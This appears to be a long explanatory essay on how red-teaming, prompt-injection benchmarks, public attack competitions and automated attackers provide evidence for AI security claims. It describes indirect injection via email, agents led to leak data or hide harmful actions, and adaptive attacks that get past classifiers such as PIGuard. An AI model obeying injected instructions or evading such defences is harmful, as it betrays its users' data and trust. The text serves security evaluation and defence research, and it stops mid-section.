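# Adversarial testing and published results as evidence for the security of AI software

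## Security claims about AI software and what a test can show

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies now build these models into software that reads documents, writes code and handles correspondence, and many tell customers the software resists attack. A security claim is a statement that a named system resists named attackers under stated conditions. Developers support such claims mostly with red-teaming, attacking a system as an adversary would, by hand or by machine. They publish many of the results in system cards, the reports on tests and known risks that accompany a new model. Whether the results support a claim depends on exactly what the developer claimed and on the kind of test used.

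### An assistant that reads email

An assistant that reads its user's email, answers questions about it and can send messages is an agent, a model that acts through tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as a loop. The surrounding software prompts the model, carries out the action the output calls for, such as searching the inbox or sending a message, puts the result into the next prompt and starts again. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of every email therefore all reach the model as text.

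Prompt injection exploits this mixture by placing instructions in the system's input to redirect it. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's standing instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party hides the instructions in content that the assistant will read. For example, a stranger sends the user an email, the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the model treats a sentence in that email as an instruction to forward private messages to the stranger. The attack harms the assistant's own user, even though the stranger never had access to the assistant.

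Such attacks occur outside laboratories. Microsoft has issued CVE-2025-32711, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, for an injection delivered by email. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer forbids. If the owner of the mailbox persuades the assistant to write a fraudulent letter from a bank, that is a jailbreak, but nobody has attacked the mailbox. Jailbreaks and hostile email use overlapping techniques, but the attacker, the victim and the harm are different, so a good test result against jailbreaks is weak evidence that the assistant can resist hostile email.

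The same model may also edit code or click through web pages. Each kind of environment in which someone can attack an agent is called a surface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives separate results for coding, computer use and browser use. It also distinguishes the model alone from the model with safeguards, which are protections that a developer adds around it. Anthropic's safeguards include probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a classifier, which blocks dangerous actions that the model tries to take. In the email assistant, a probe would screen incoming mail and a classifier would hold back a suspicious outgoing message. Testing the assistant with both safeguards on is therefore testing a different system than testing it with both off.

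### Making a claim that could turn out false

The maker of the email assistant could advertise that it "resists prompt injection", and no test would contradict the claim. If an attack worked, the maker could reply that "resists" never meant stopping every attack, that the attacker was unrealistically skilled, or that the customer had an old version. Real claims can be nearly as vague. For example, the developer Willison (2026) reposted a remark by Boris Cherny of Anthropic that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

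Cherny pointed readers to the system card, which breaks the claim into parts that an outsider can examine. In the coding test, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. Its attacks were refined on earlier models, and it then gets 200 attempts at Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios. In the browser test, professional red-teamers supply the attacks, with 10 attempts in each of 129 environments. The phrase "very hard" doesn't distinguish between these tests. Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the target deployment in such detail and risk detection each time they try. That is fair, but an attacker tuned on older models has less of an advantage than one tuned on the model under test.

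A threat model states who attacks, what they want, what they know and can reach, and how many tries they get. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the threat model for jailbreaks as a triple, *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*). The success criterion *s* assigns 1 to a response that counts as a failure of the system and 0 to any other. *D* is a distribution over attackers' goals. *C* specifies the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information.

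The same scheme applies to the email assistant. Let *s* be 1 whenever private data leaves the mailbox for an address the user did not approve. Let *D* be a list of things worth stealing from a mailbox, weighted by how often thieves want them. Let *C* state that the attacker can send email, knows which filter is running and sees none of the assistant's output. The maker can then claim that version 4.1, with the filter on, leaks private data for fewer than one goal in a hundred when the attacker may send 50 emails per goal. A test could show this claim to be false. If the attacker can read the assistant's replies, or the maker ships version 4.2, the claim changes and needs new evidence.

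The limit of 50 emails, the attempt budget, gives the security claim an endpoint that a test can reach. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that nobody can falsify a prediction that something will happen unless the prediction comes with an interval. No number of years without a successful attack can refute the claim that someone will eventually break this assistant, or confirm the claim that nobody ever will.

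The criterion for a successful attack has to be set before the attack. Shortly after Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5, a hacker announced a jailbreak and the company replied that it was not a real one (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Such a dispute has no obvious end unless both sides have already agreed on what counts as a jailbreak. The definition also has to be relevant as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that defining unsafe output as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would be exact but unrelated to safety.

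A workable criterion for a successful attack is easier to write for email, because software can check whether a message was sent. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant that had a tool for sending mail. An attack counted only if the assistant retrieved the hostile email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model called the tool with the right recipient and content.

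### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, testers traditionally used red-teaming to find out what kinds of attack work, and they increasingly use it to produce numbers. The two uses need different methods.

To show that a failure exists, a tester can search in any way, including by following hunches or spending a week on one promising trick. A single email that makes the assistant leak refutes a claim of immunity, even if the email is atypical, as long as the record is good enough for others to confirm the leak. The developer also learns something specific to repair. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main advantage of red teams over fixed benchmarks is their freedom to adapt to the system they are testing.

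Estimating how often an AI assistant's security fails requires a sampling design. The tester has to define the population of goals and attacks that the estimate covers, draw from that population, decide in advance how many times to run each attack and who or what judges success, and then count every result, including failed attacks. A red-teamer who drops dead ends and pursues leads also accumulates successes and failures, but their ratio reflects the red-teamer's working habits as much as it reflects the assistant. Papers may still report this ratio as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or goals judged to have succeeded.

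A calculation in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much the two uses differ. Suppose the assistant fails on either 1% or 0.5% of hostile emails, and a tester wants to know which. Kaur measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If 520 independent trials produce no failures, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One failure still shifts them that way by a factor of nearly 7, because about five failures would be expected at a 1% rate. That one failure disproves the claim that the assistant is immune, but the overall result is still evidence for the lower failure rate.

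Kaur says that in this region a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. That is correct, but at these rates both results are evidence that the software is secure, so the test with no failures does not outweigh any evidence of danger.

When failures are rarer, a test with no failures is much weaker evidence. If the candidate failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 trials without a failure shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. Rates this low still matter for an email assistant, because a thief who sends hostile mail in bulk can profit from one success in a thousand.

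### What a failed search is worth

Herley argues more broadly that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, since a system with no known flaw may still have one that nobody has found. One successful attack can therefore refute a claim that certain defences are sufficient, but no observation can refute a claim that a defence is necessary, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure. If a company that sells mail filters says that every assistant without one is insecure, no assistant's clean record can prove the company wrong.

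One might conclude that failed attacks teach nothing. Kaur argues against this, persuasively. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a given search would break a weak assistant, and *q*₀ the probability that it would break a strong one. After *n* independent searches that all fail, the odds that the assistant is weak change by the factor

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

If the search breaks weak assistants 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, one failure to break an assistant divides the odds that it is weak by nine. If the search breaks both kinds equally often, or is too ineffective to break either, the factor is 1 and a failure is no evidence of strength, however impressive the attackers' record. These are Kaur's illustrative values, and in practice testers seldom know *q*₁ or *q*₀. They can get some idea by having the same attackers try to break an assistant already known to be weak.

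In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited anyone to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. The result is encouraging, and it left Irarrázaval less worried about prompt injection, though still unwilling to give an agent arbitrary permissions.

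Irarrázaval's own account shows that the search was weaker than its size suggests. The assistant was told not to reply because replies cost too much, so attackers could learn little from their mistakes. At first it processed emails in batches, and a clumsy attack at the top of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that the volume looked like a coordinated security exercise. The 6,000 attempts were therefore far from independent. The experiment also used only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody knows whether the same crowd would have broken a weaker one. The result supports only the claim that this assistant withstood one-shot emails from volunteers who had almost no feedback.

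Abdelnabi and colleagues gave their contestants much more information than Irarrázaval did. They disclosed how the assistant selected emails and how each defence worked, and after every submission they reported which stages it had passed. They withheld the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the exact name of the sending tool. Some emails passed every stage. The two experiments used different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of feedback. But if no attack had succeeded in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, that result would have deserved more weight than the same result in Irarrázaval's.

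According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's findings also depend on factors such as who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. NIST adds that evaluations reflect a particular moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do.

### How conventional software differs

Security testing is much older than language models, and Herley's asymmetry has always applied to it. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a running system, and their failure to do so is limited evidence that the system is secure. Conventional software allows other kinds of evidence as well. Reviewers can read the source code. When somebody finds a flaw, it can receive a number in a shared catalogue that identifies the affected versions. The developer then changes the faulty lines,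 issues a patch, and repeats the original attack to confirm that it no longer works.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents AI red-teaming as an extension of this tradition, with additions for systems whose behaviour emerges from training and whose failures are hard to explain. The testing skills carry over to AI, but much of the supporting evidence does not. The comparison with SQL injection, the flaw security engineers most often compare with prompt injection, shows why.

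In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can remove this flaw with parameterised queries, which make the database treat anything in the form as data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far, and both have the same standing. David C therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, and advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop it.

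Test results also depend on chance, since the same email may fool the assistant on one run and fail on the next. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a success rate measured in one session may not reproduce in another, and they recommend repeated runs. Suppose an email works once in 50 runs. A tester who tries it once will probably miss it, while an attacker who sends 100 copies has about an 87% chance of getting through, if the runs are independent. Checking a repair also takes many runs. If the email fails once after the patch, that shows almost nothing, because it would have failed 98% of the time anyway. The email must fail about 150 times in a row before luck is an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

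A whole class of natural-language attacks is hard to stop by blocking known examples. David C notes that an attack can be rephrased in endless ways to get past a list of forbidden phrases. For the second phase of their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened the defences and added a blocklist designed to catch paraphrases of earlier attacks as well as exact copies. Contestants still found emails that worked, though fewer than in the first phase.

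Developers sometimes fix a vulnerability by retraining the model. A reviewer can see what an ordinary software patch changed by comparing the two versions of the program line by line. Retraining instead changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and NIST observes that outsiders may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they audit open-source code. The new model may resist the old attack but behave differently elsewhere in ways nobody intended, and the earlier test results apply only to the model it replaced.

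None of this applies to the ordinary code around the model, and David C recommends putting the main protection there. One rule in the post, which grew out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. The software would therefore withhold the sending tool while the email assistant reads a stranger's message. The maker could then claim that no stranger's email can trigger an outgoing message, and a reviewer could check this by reading the code that enforces the rule. However, the assistant could not answer strangers without help, and answering them may be much of what the customer wanted it to do. If the maker leaves the tool available, the claim depends on how the model behaves under attack.

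## How attack suites are assembled

An attack suite is a set of scenarios for testing how a model behaves under attack, usually with a collection of attacks written for them. Its builders choose the scenarios, define what counts as success, obtain attacks, remove duplicates, and select which of the rest to keep. Later, they decide whether to replace those attacks. A model's score depends partly on these choices.

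### Scenarios and criteria for success

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a test environment of the same name, which academic researchers still use widely. The environment originally had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user's harmless task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user may ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team lead, while the attacker wants calendar events sent to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the scenarios cover office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. The hostile text is placed where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairings, so two scores may come from different sets of cases.

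When the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred, so no person or model has to interpret what happened. AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goals when the user asks for them directly. An agent that can't make bank transfers will fail to make one for an attacker, and without this test, that failure would be mistaken for resistance to the attack.

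Other designers want to count harms that a program can't detect. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition, counted an attack only if the user would probably not notice it. Its organisers, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describe two judges that decided whether an attack succeeded in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on several criteria, which always included concealment, and every score had to exceed 7. Most scenarios used both.

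This requirement changes how the models compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, and only about 24% of its harmful actions passed the second judge, which implies it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus to attacks that stay hidden, but only about eight times as vulnerable to attacks in general. The second comparison may matter more to a customer whose files have been deleted.

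A harmful action is harder for a model to recognise as hostile when it resembles the agent's ordinary work, as it did in the tests by Dziemian and colleagues. In one scenario, the attacker tries to get an agent that sorts email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. The attacker could also see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Even so, many suites cover only a small part of what an agent does in use. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, criticise existing evaluations for often being small, purely simulated or limited to a few of the channels through which hostile text can arrive.

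### Writers, experts and bounty hunters

The easiest attacks to produce are those that a suite's developers write themselves. The AgentDojo paper acknowledges that its own attacks are relatively simple, and the suite's lasting value has been in letting researchers run other people's attacks and compare models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, used all four AgentDojo domains to compare 13 models from six providers.

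Companies also pay experts to attack their systems. Microsoft's AI red team dates from 2018 and has tested 100 generative AI models and products. According to Willison's summary of its lessons, the team began with attacks on older machine-learning systems and found that plain written prompts mattered more against language models than attacks that require calculations on the model's internals. Experts can examine a complete product, but OpenAI explained in *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduced its automated attacker, that human exercises take a lot of time to design and run and cannot produce enough varied attacks to train a model on.

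In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each working attack they report. Earlier system cards from Anthropic gave results from a live bounty in which participants attacked the newest model directly, so the attacks were never out of date. The bounty for Claude Opus 5 was still being set up when its card appeared, so customers reading the card at launch had no results from it. A bounty also tends to produce a list of flaws without showing how often attacks fail, because participants have little reason to report failed attempts.

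### Two public competitions

Public competitions record failures as well as successes, and they attract far more attackers than a company could hire. Gray Swan, the maker of Shade, has run two large ones.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) competition of March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models that acted as agents in 44 scenarios. They tried to make the agents leak confidential information, adopt goals that conflicted with their rules, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. They could attack as the user or hide instructions in outside data. Gray Swan paid for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break an agent. AI judges made the initial rulings, and experts from the UK and US governments' AI institutes decided appeals that needed a closer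 look.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 of them succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct attacks and 12.7% overall. These rates are higher than the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded because the organisers divided by user sessions, and a session could presumably contain many attempts. Claude models had the lowest rates. The organisers warn that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because the model was added late, when contestants had had weeks to practise.

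Attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Adapting one template to each scenario took little more than changing the harmful request. The template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% each on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed, with 13 models, 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. It covered only indirect attacks. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a screen. The organisers disguised the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so that participants would not all attack the same famous model. Participants could try an attack and see the response before submitting it for judging. They made about 272,000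 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result for Opus 4.5 is less reassuring when counted by scenario, because contestants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, excluding four trial scenarios. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model also rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

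In a competition, participants choose which models to attack. A small number of skilled participants accounted for a large share of the Arena's results, and anyone could reuse a trick from one model on another. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and that the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. Differences in the number of attackers are therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, though these counts reveal little about the skill of the people who chose each model.

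To study transfer, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on two that were not in the competition. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Transfer was mostly one-way. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL had a 0% success rate on Opus. The organisers suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to overcome strong safety training. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the same model, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

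### Attackers trained by machine

Developers can also train a model to write attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) describes an early version from OpenAI, in which models the size of GPT-3.5 learned to plant instructions in content that GPT-4 Turbo would read. Training its successor, GPT-Red, used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

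*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good results and adjusts towards whatever earned it. The software interrupts a defending model mid-task and lets GPT-Red alter one thing an outsider might control, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the threat model, for example by changing a file a real attacker could not reach. The defender then resumes its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task, and both models are updated.

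OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people in a copy of the Arena. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and human red-teamers broke it in 13%. The comparison was uneven because the people had 13 models to choose from and GPT-5.1 was available only in the last wave of the competition. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce. GPT-Red has also worked outside test environments. After practising on a simulation, it persuaded the agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

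An attacker no longer needs such specialised training. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model from Google. The researchers had trouble comparing their method with earlier ones because few of them have code that others can run. Their attacker broke six of 80 scenarios and the earlier method they used as a baseline broke two, which is too few to conclude much about either method.

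### Copies of the same attack

Contestants and models trained to write attacks both reuse what has worked before. Suppose a suite has 100 attacks, of which 60 are rewordings of one trick and the other 40 use eight different tricks. A model that fails on all of them and then learns to resist the first trick will improve from 100 failures to 40, although eight of the nine tricks still work.

The Arena's organisers removed exact copies by computing a hash, a short code derived from the text, for each attack and discarding those with matching codes. This method doesn't catch near copies, because changing a single comma produces a new hash. When the organisers later grouped successful attacks by similarity, they found 63 from one participant that differed only minimally. Together, these had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers also noticed that some people made many attempts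 with a single strategy, but left these in the data because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves more because their training usually rewards only success. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a defender in three separate runs and compared the variety of its attacks before and after training. The attacks became less varied while their success rate continued to rise. Tava chose when to stop training after looking at interim results, which weakens the statistical confidence but not the basic observation. In OpenAI's early trials with a single defender, the attacker also often settled on one narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders helped, since a trick that beats one may fail against another.

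*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports an experiment on how this repetition affects a defence. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model in 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. PISmith produced about 19 attacks for each task it broke, so even without comparing their wording, the attack count greatly overstates how many separate failures the tool found.

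The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with a highest failure rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other. These rates represent 19 and 11 failures on only 40 tasks, which were chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. If the two collections were equally good, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried.

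The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Both tools include a measure meant to keep attacks varied, but it responds to differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, had already noted that attackers learn to exploit such measures, and according to Zorz, RL-Hammer did so by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The team's own system rewards techniques it has not used before, and models trained with it resisted attacks better. However, the system also teaches the model to check whether each action serves the user's request, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone.

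A more direct remedy is to count techniques. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sort injections into six classes and 34 techniques by how the text is constructed, and report how many techniques produced at least one success. Their tool, AutoPI, succeeded with 31 techniques against one model in AgentDojo, and none of three rival tools succeeded with more than 22. They also found that a raw count of successes can mean little, since one rival broke four scenarios with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the target but used the same text in all four.

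AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it works through the same list of techniques that Damianakis and Psounis wrote and use to score it. They did take care over the labelling, using three runs of a language model that weren't told which tool had produced each text. The argument for measuring variety doesn't depend on AutoPI's lead. They cite an earlier system in which a search that reused successful attacks succeeded more often than one that explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities compared with 81. They also report that the agent benchmarks researchers usually use to test defences cover only two to four of their six classes. This may help explain why, as *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) observes, many defences first reported as effective later proved much less robust against more diverse attacks.

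### Which attacks to keep

A competition produces far more successful attacks than anyone wants to run on every new model. For the ART benchmark, Gray Swan applied a stricter AI judge and then kept up to five attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. It kept 4,700 of a possible 4,840 across 22 models and 44 scenarios, so nearly every model contributed its full quota.

The Arena's organisers set a limit of nine attacks per pairing, but the robust models failed too rarely to reach it. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks, less than 2%, came from successes against Opus 4.5. Most of the others had succeeded against weaker models, and such attacks rarely work on stronger ones. A robust model will therefore score well on a collection like this partly because few of the attacks could threaten any robust model.

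The benchmark that Anthropic now reports comes from a later competition in the same series, with 28 new scenarios. Its builders removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between the target models. This makes the benchmark harder, since the attacks that transfer most widely tend to be those that beat robust models. They are also useful to an attacker who doesn't know which model the target uses. But the selection discards attacks that exploit a peculiarity of one model. Dziemian and colleagues found that the most successful strategies differed between model families, so such peculiarities exist, and an attacker who knows which model an email assistant uses can look for them. A good score on the benchmark is therefore evidence that a model lacks the weaknesses other models share.

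Selection also biases the benchmark against any model that was a target. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each attack has an independent 10% chance of working on each. Contestants write 1,000 attacks against the first model, and the organisers keep the 100 or so that succeed. If an attack that worked once always works again, the first model will fail on all 100 and the second on about ten. Real attacks repeat less reliably and transfer between models more often, so the real gap is smaller, but the bias is in the same direction. Anthropic therefore warns that results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, are not directly comparable with the others.

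The disadvantage probably extends to models closely related to a target, since models from one developer tend to share weaknesses. After the first Arena competition, however, the organisers gave each partner laboratory the complete attack data on its own models. A laboratory that trains on this data could do better on later benchmarks built from similar attacks, even if its next model was never a target.

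### When a suite wears out

A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates them. If one model fails on three attacks in 1,000 and another on six, the second may be twice as vulnerable, but a difference of three failures could easily be due to chance.

In 2025, a single attempt made models fail in 20% to 60% of the ART benchmark's scenarios, and ten attempts broke most models in nearly all of them. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The same month, OpenAI reported that its latest model had saturated several of the company's own indirect-injection benchmarks, covering developer tools and browsing, with scores above 97%.

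A saturated benchmark can mean that models have become more secure, that developers have trained on similar attacks, or both. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in OpenAI's copy of the Arena data, counting one ruling that reviewers corrected. But new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios still succeeded just under 4% of the time.

Developers can delay saturation by testing on a held-out set of attacks that they have not used in training. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept all agentic coding tasks out of this training. The second precaution is stricter because the two halves may share techniques, while an entirely new kind of task tests whether the model's resistance carries over to unfamiliar situations. Gray Swan instead planned to keep the ART benchmark as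 a private leaderboard and refresh it through later competitions.

Builders can also update the scenarios. *PISmith* (2026) describes AgentDyn, which builds on AgentDojo but replaces its short, formulaic tasks with open-ended ones. The new tasks contain both legitimate and hostile instructions, so a model can't pass by ignoring every instruction it reads. *OpenART* (2026) lets the environment change during testing, while the user's task and a hidden definition of unsafe behaviour keep the same meaning. Dziemian and colleagues intend to update their benchmark every quarter with new competitions.

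Scores from before and after an update to the suite can't be compared directly, because a model that fails on 2% of this quarter's attacks may be more or less secure than one that failed on 2% of last quarter's. The suite's builders can restore the comparison by running older models on the new attacks, if those models are still available. But some of the older models will have been targets in the competition that produced the attacks, and their scores will look worse for that reason alone.

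## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

Even a refreshed suite is usually a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks written before its builders saw the system under test. An adaptive attacker watches how the system responds and changes the attack until one succeeds. A system can do very well against a static set and badly against an adaptive attacker.

### Why a perfect score can mean little

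Suppose the maker of the email assistant adds a filter that screens incoming mail, runs several hundred AgentDojo attacks and sees none succeed. The attacks might all have failed without the filter. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence at all, so almost any filter in front of that model would appear nearly perfect. The maker can check for this by running the same attacks with the filter off.

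Another possibility is that the filter has learned only what the collected attacks look like. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that in many of the datasets developers use to train defences, the attacks come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or keep to a few topics. A model trained on such data may react to those features alone, and so also reject harmless text that shares them.

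*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the failures of four common kinds of defence to a similar cause. Each looks for signs of a known injection, in the text the agent has read or in how the model behaves after reading it. None checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can therefore get past all four by rewording the attack, as they could with a list of forbidden phrases.

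PIGuard is a classifier built to detect prompt injections. When Ma and colleagues used it to protect an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded. They then had a second language model revise the attack over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked, and the success rate rose to 28%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the rate rose only to 4.6%, so the increase depends heavily on the model behind the filter.

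PIGuard missed more attacks when users left more decisions to the assistant. The revised attacks got past it in 17% of the tasks where the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54% of the open-ended ones. A hostile instruction stands out in a fully specified task. But if the user asks the assistant to do whatever is on a to-do list, the attacker can write the hostile instruction as another item on the list, without making it look like an instruction to the model. An average over both kinds of task would understate how often attacks get past PIGuard for a customer who bought the assistant to delegate open-ended work.

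### Defences for image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers had encountered this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting such images and showed in 2017 that adaptive attackers could evade all of them.

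A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained why many newer defences had looked strong. The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the classifier more likely to err. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, seven worked by making the gradient missing, random or useless. This stalled the attack and made the defence appear robust, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient in other ways and, within each original paper's threat model, broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

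They also listed signs that an attack has failed because of its own faults. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so an attack that fails under those conditions isn't working properly. An attack with full access to the model should also do at least as well as one without it. These checks help with a difficulty in Kaur's formula, which requires the tester to know how likely a search is to break a weak system.

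Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers tested them adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also broke all 13 recent defences they examined, almost all of which had already been tested adaptively.

The designers had often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but they had to study each defence closely, and no single attack would have worked on all 13. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Language models can now do some of this tailoring, as the revised attacks on PIGuard show. But readers still learn little from the word "adaptive" in a report unless it also explains who adapted the attack, to what, and how hard they tried.

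A few defences did hold up. One was adversarial training, in which developers compute new attacks against a model throughout its training. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, a classifier trained this way still labelled 47% of a standard set of small images correctly under attack. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, its protection does not carry over to other threat models.

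### "The Attacker Moves Second"

When researchers turned to language models, most went back to fixed sets of attacks or ran generic automated attacks on small budgets. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them veterans of the image work, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three of the defences change the prompt to keep the model on its intended task or away from harmful answers, three retrain the model on example attacks, and four add a separate classifier as a filter. The other two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

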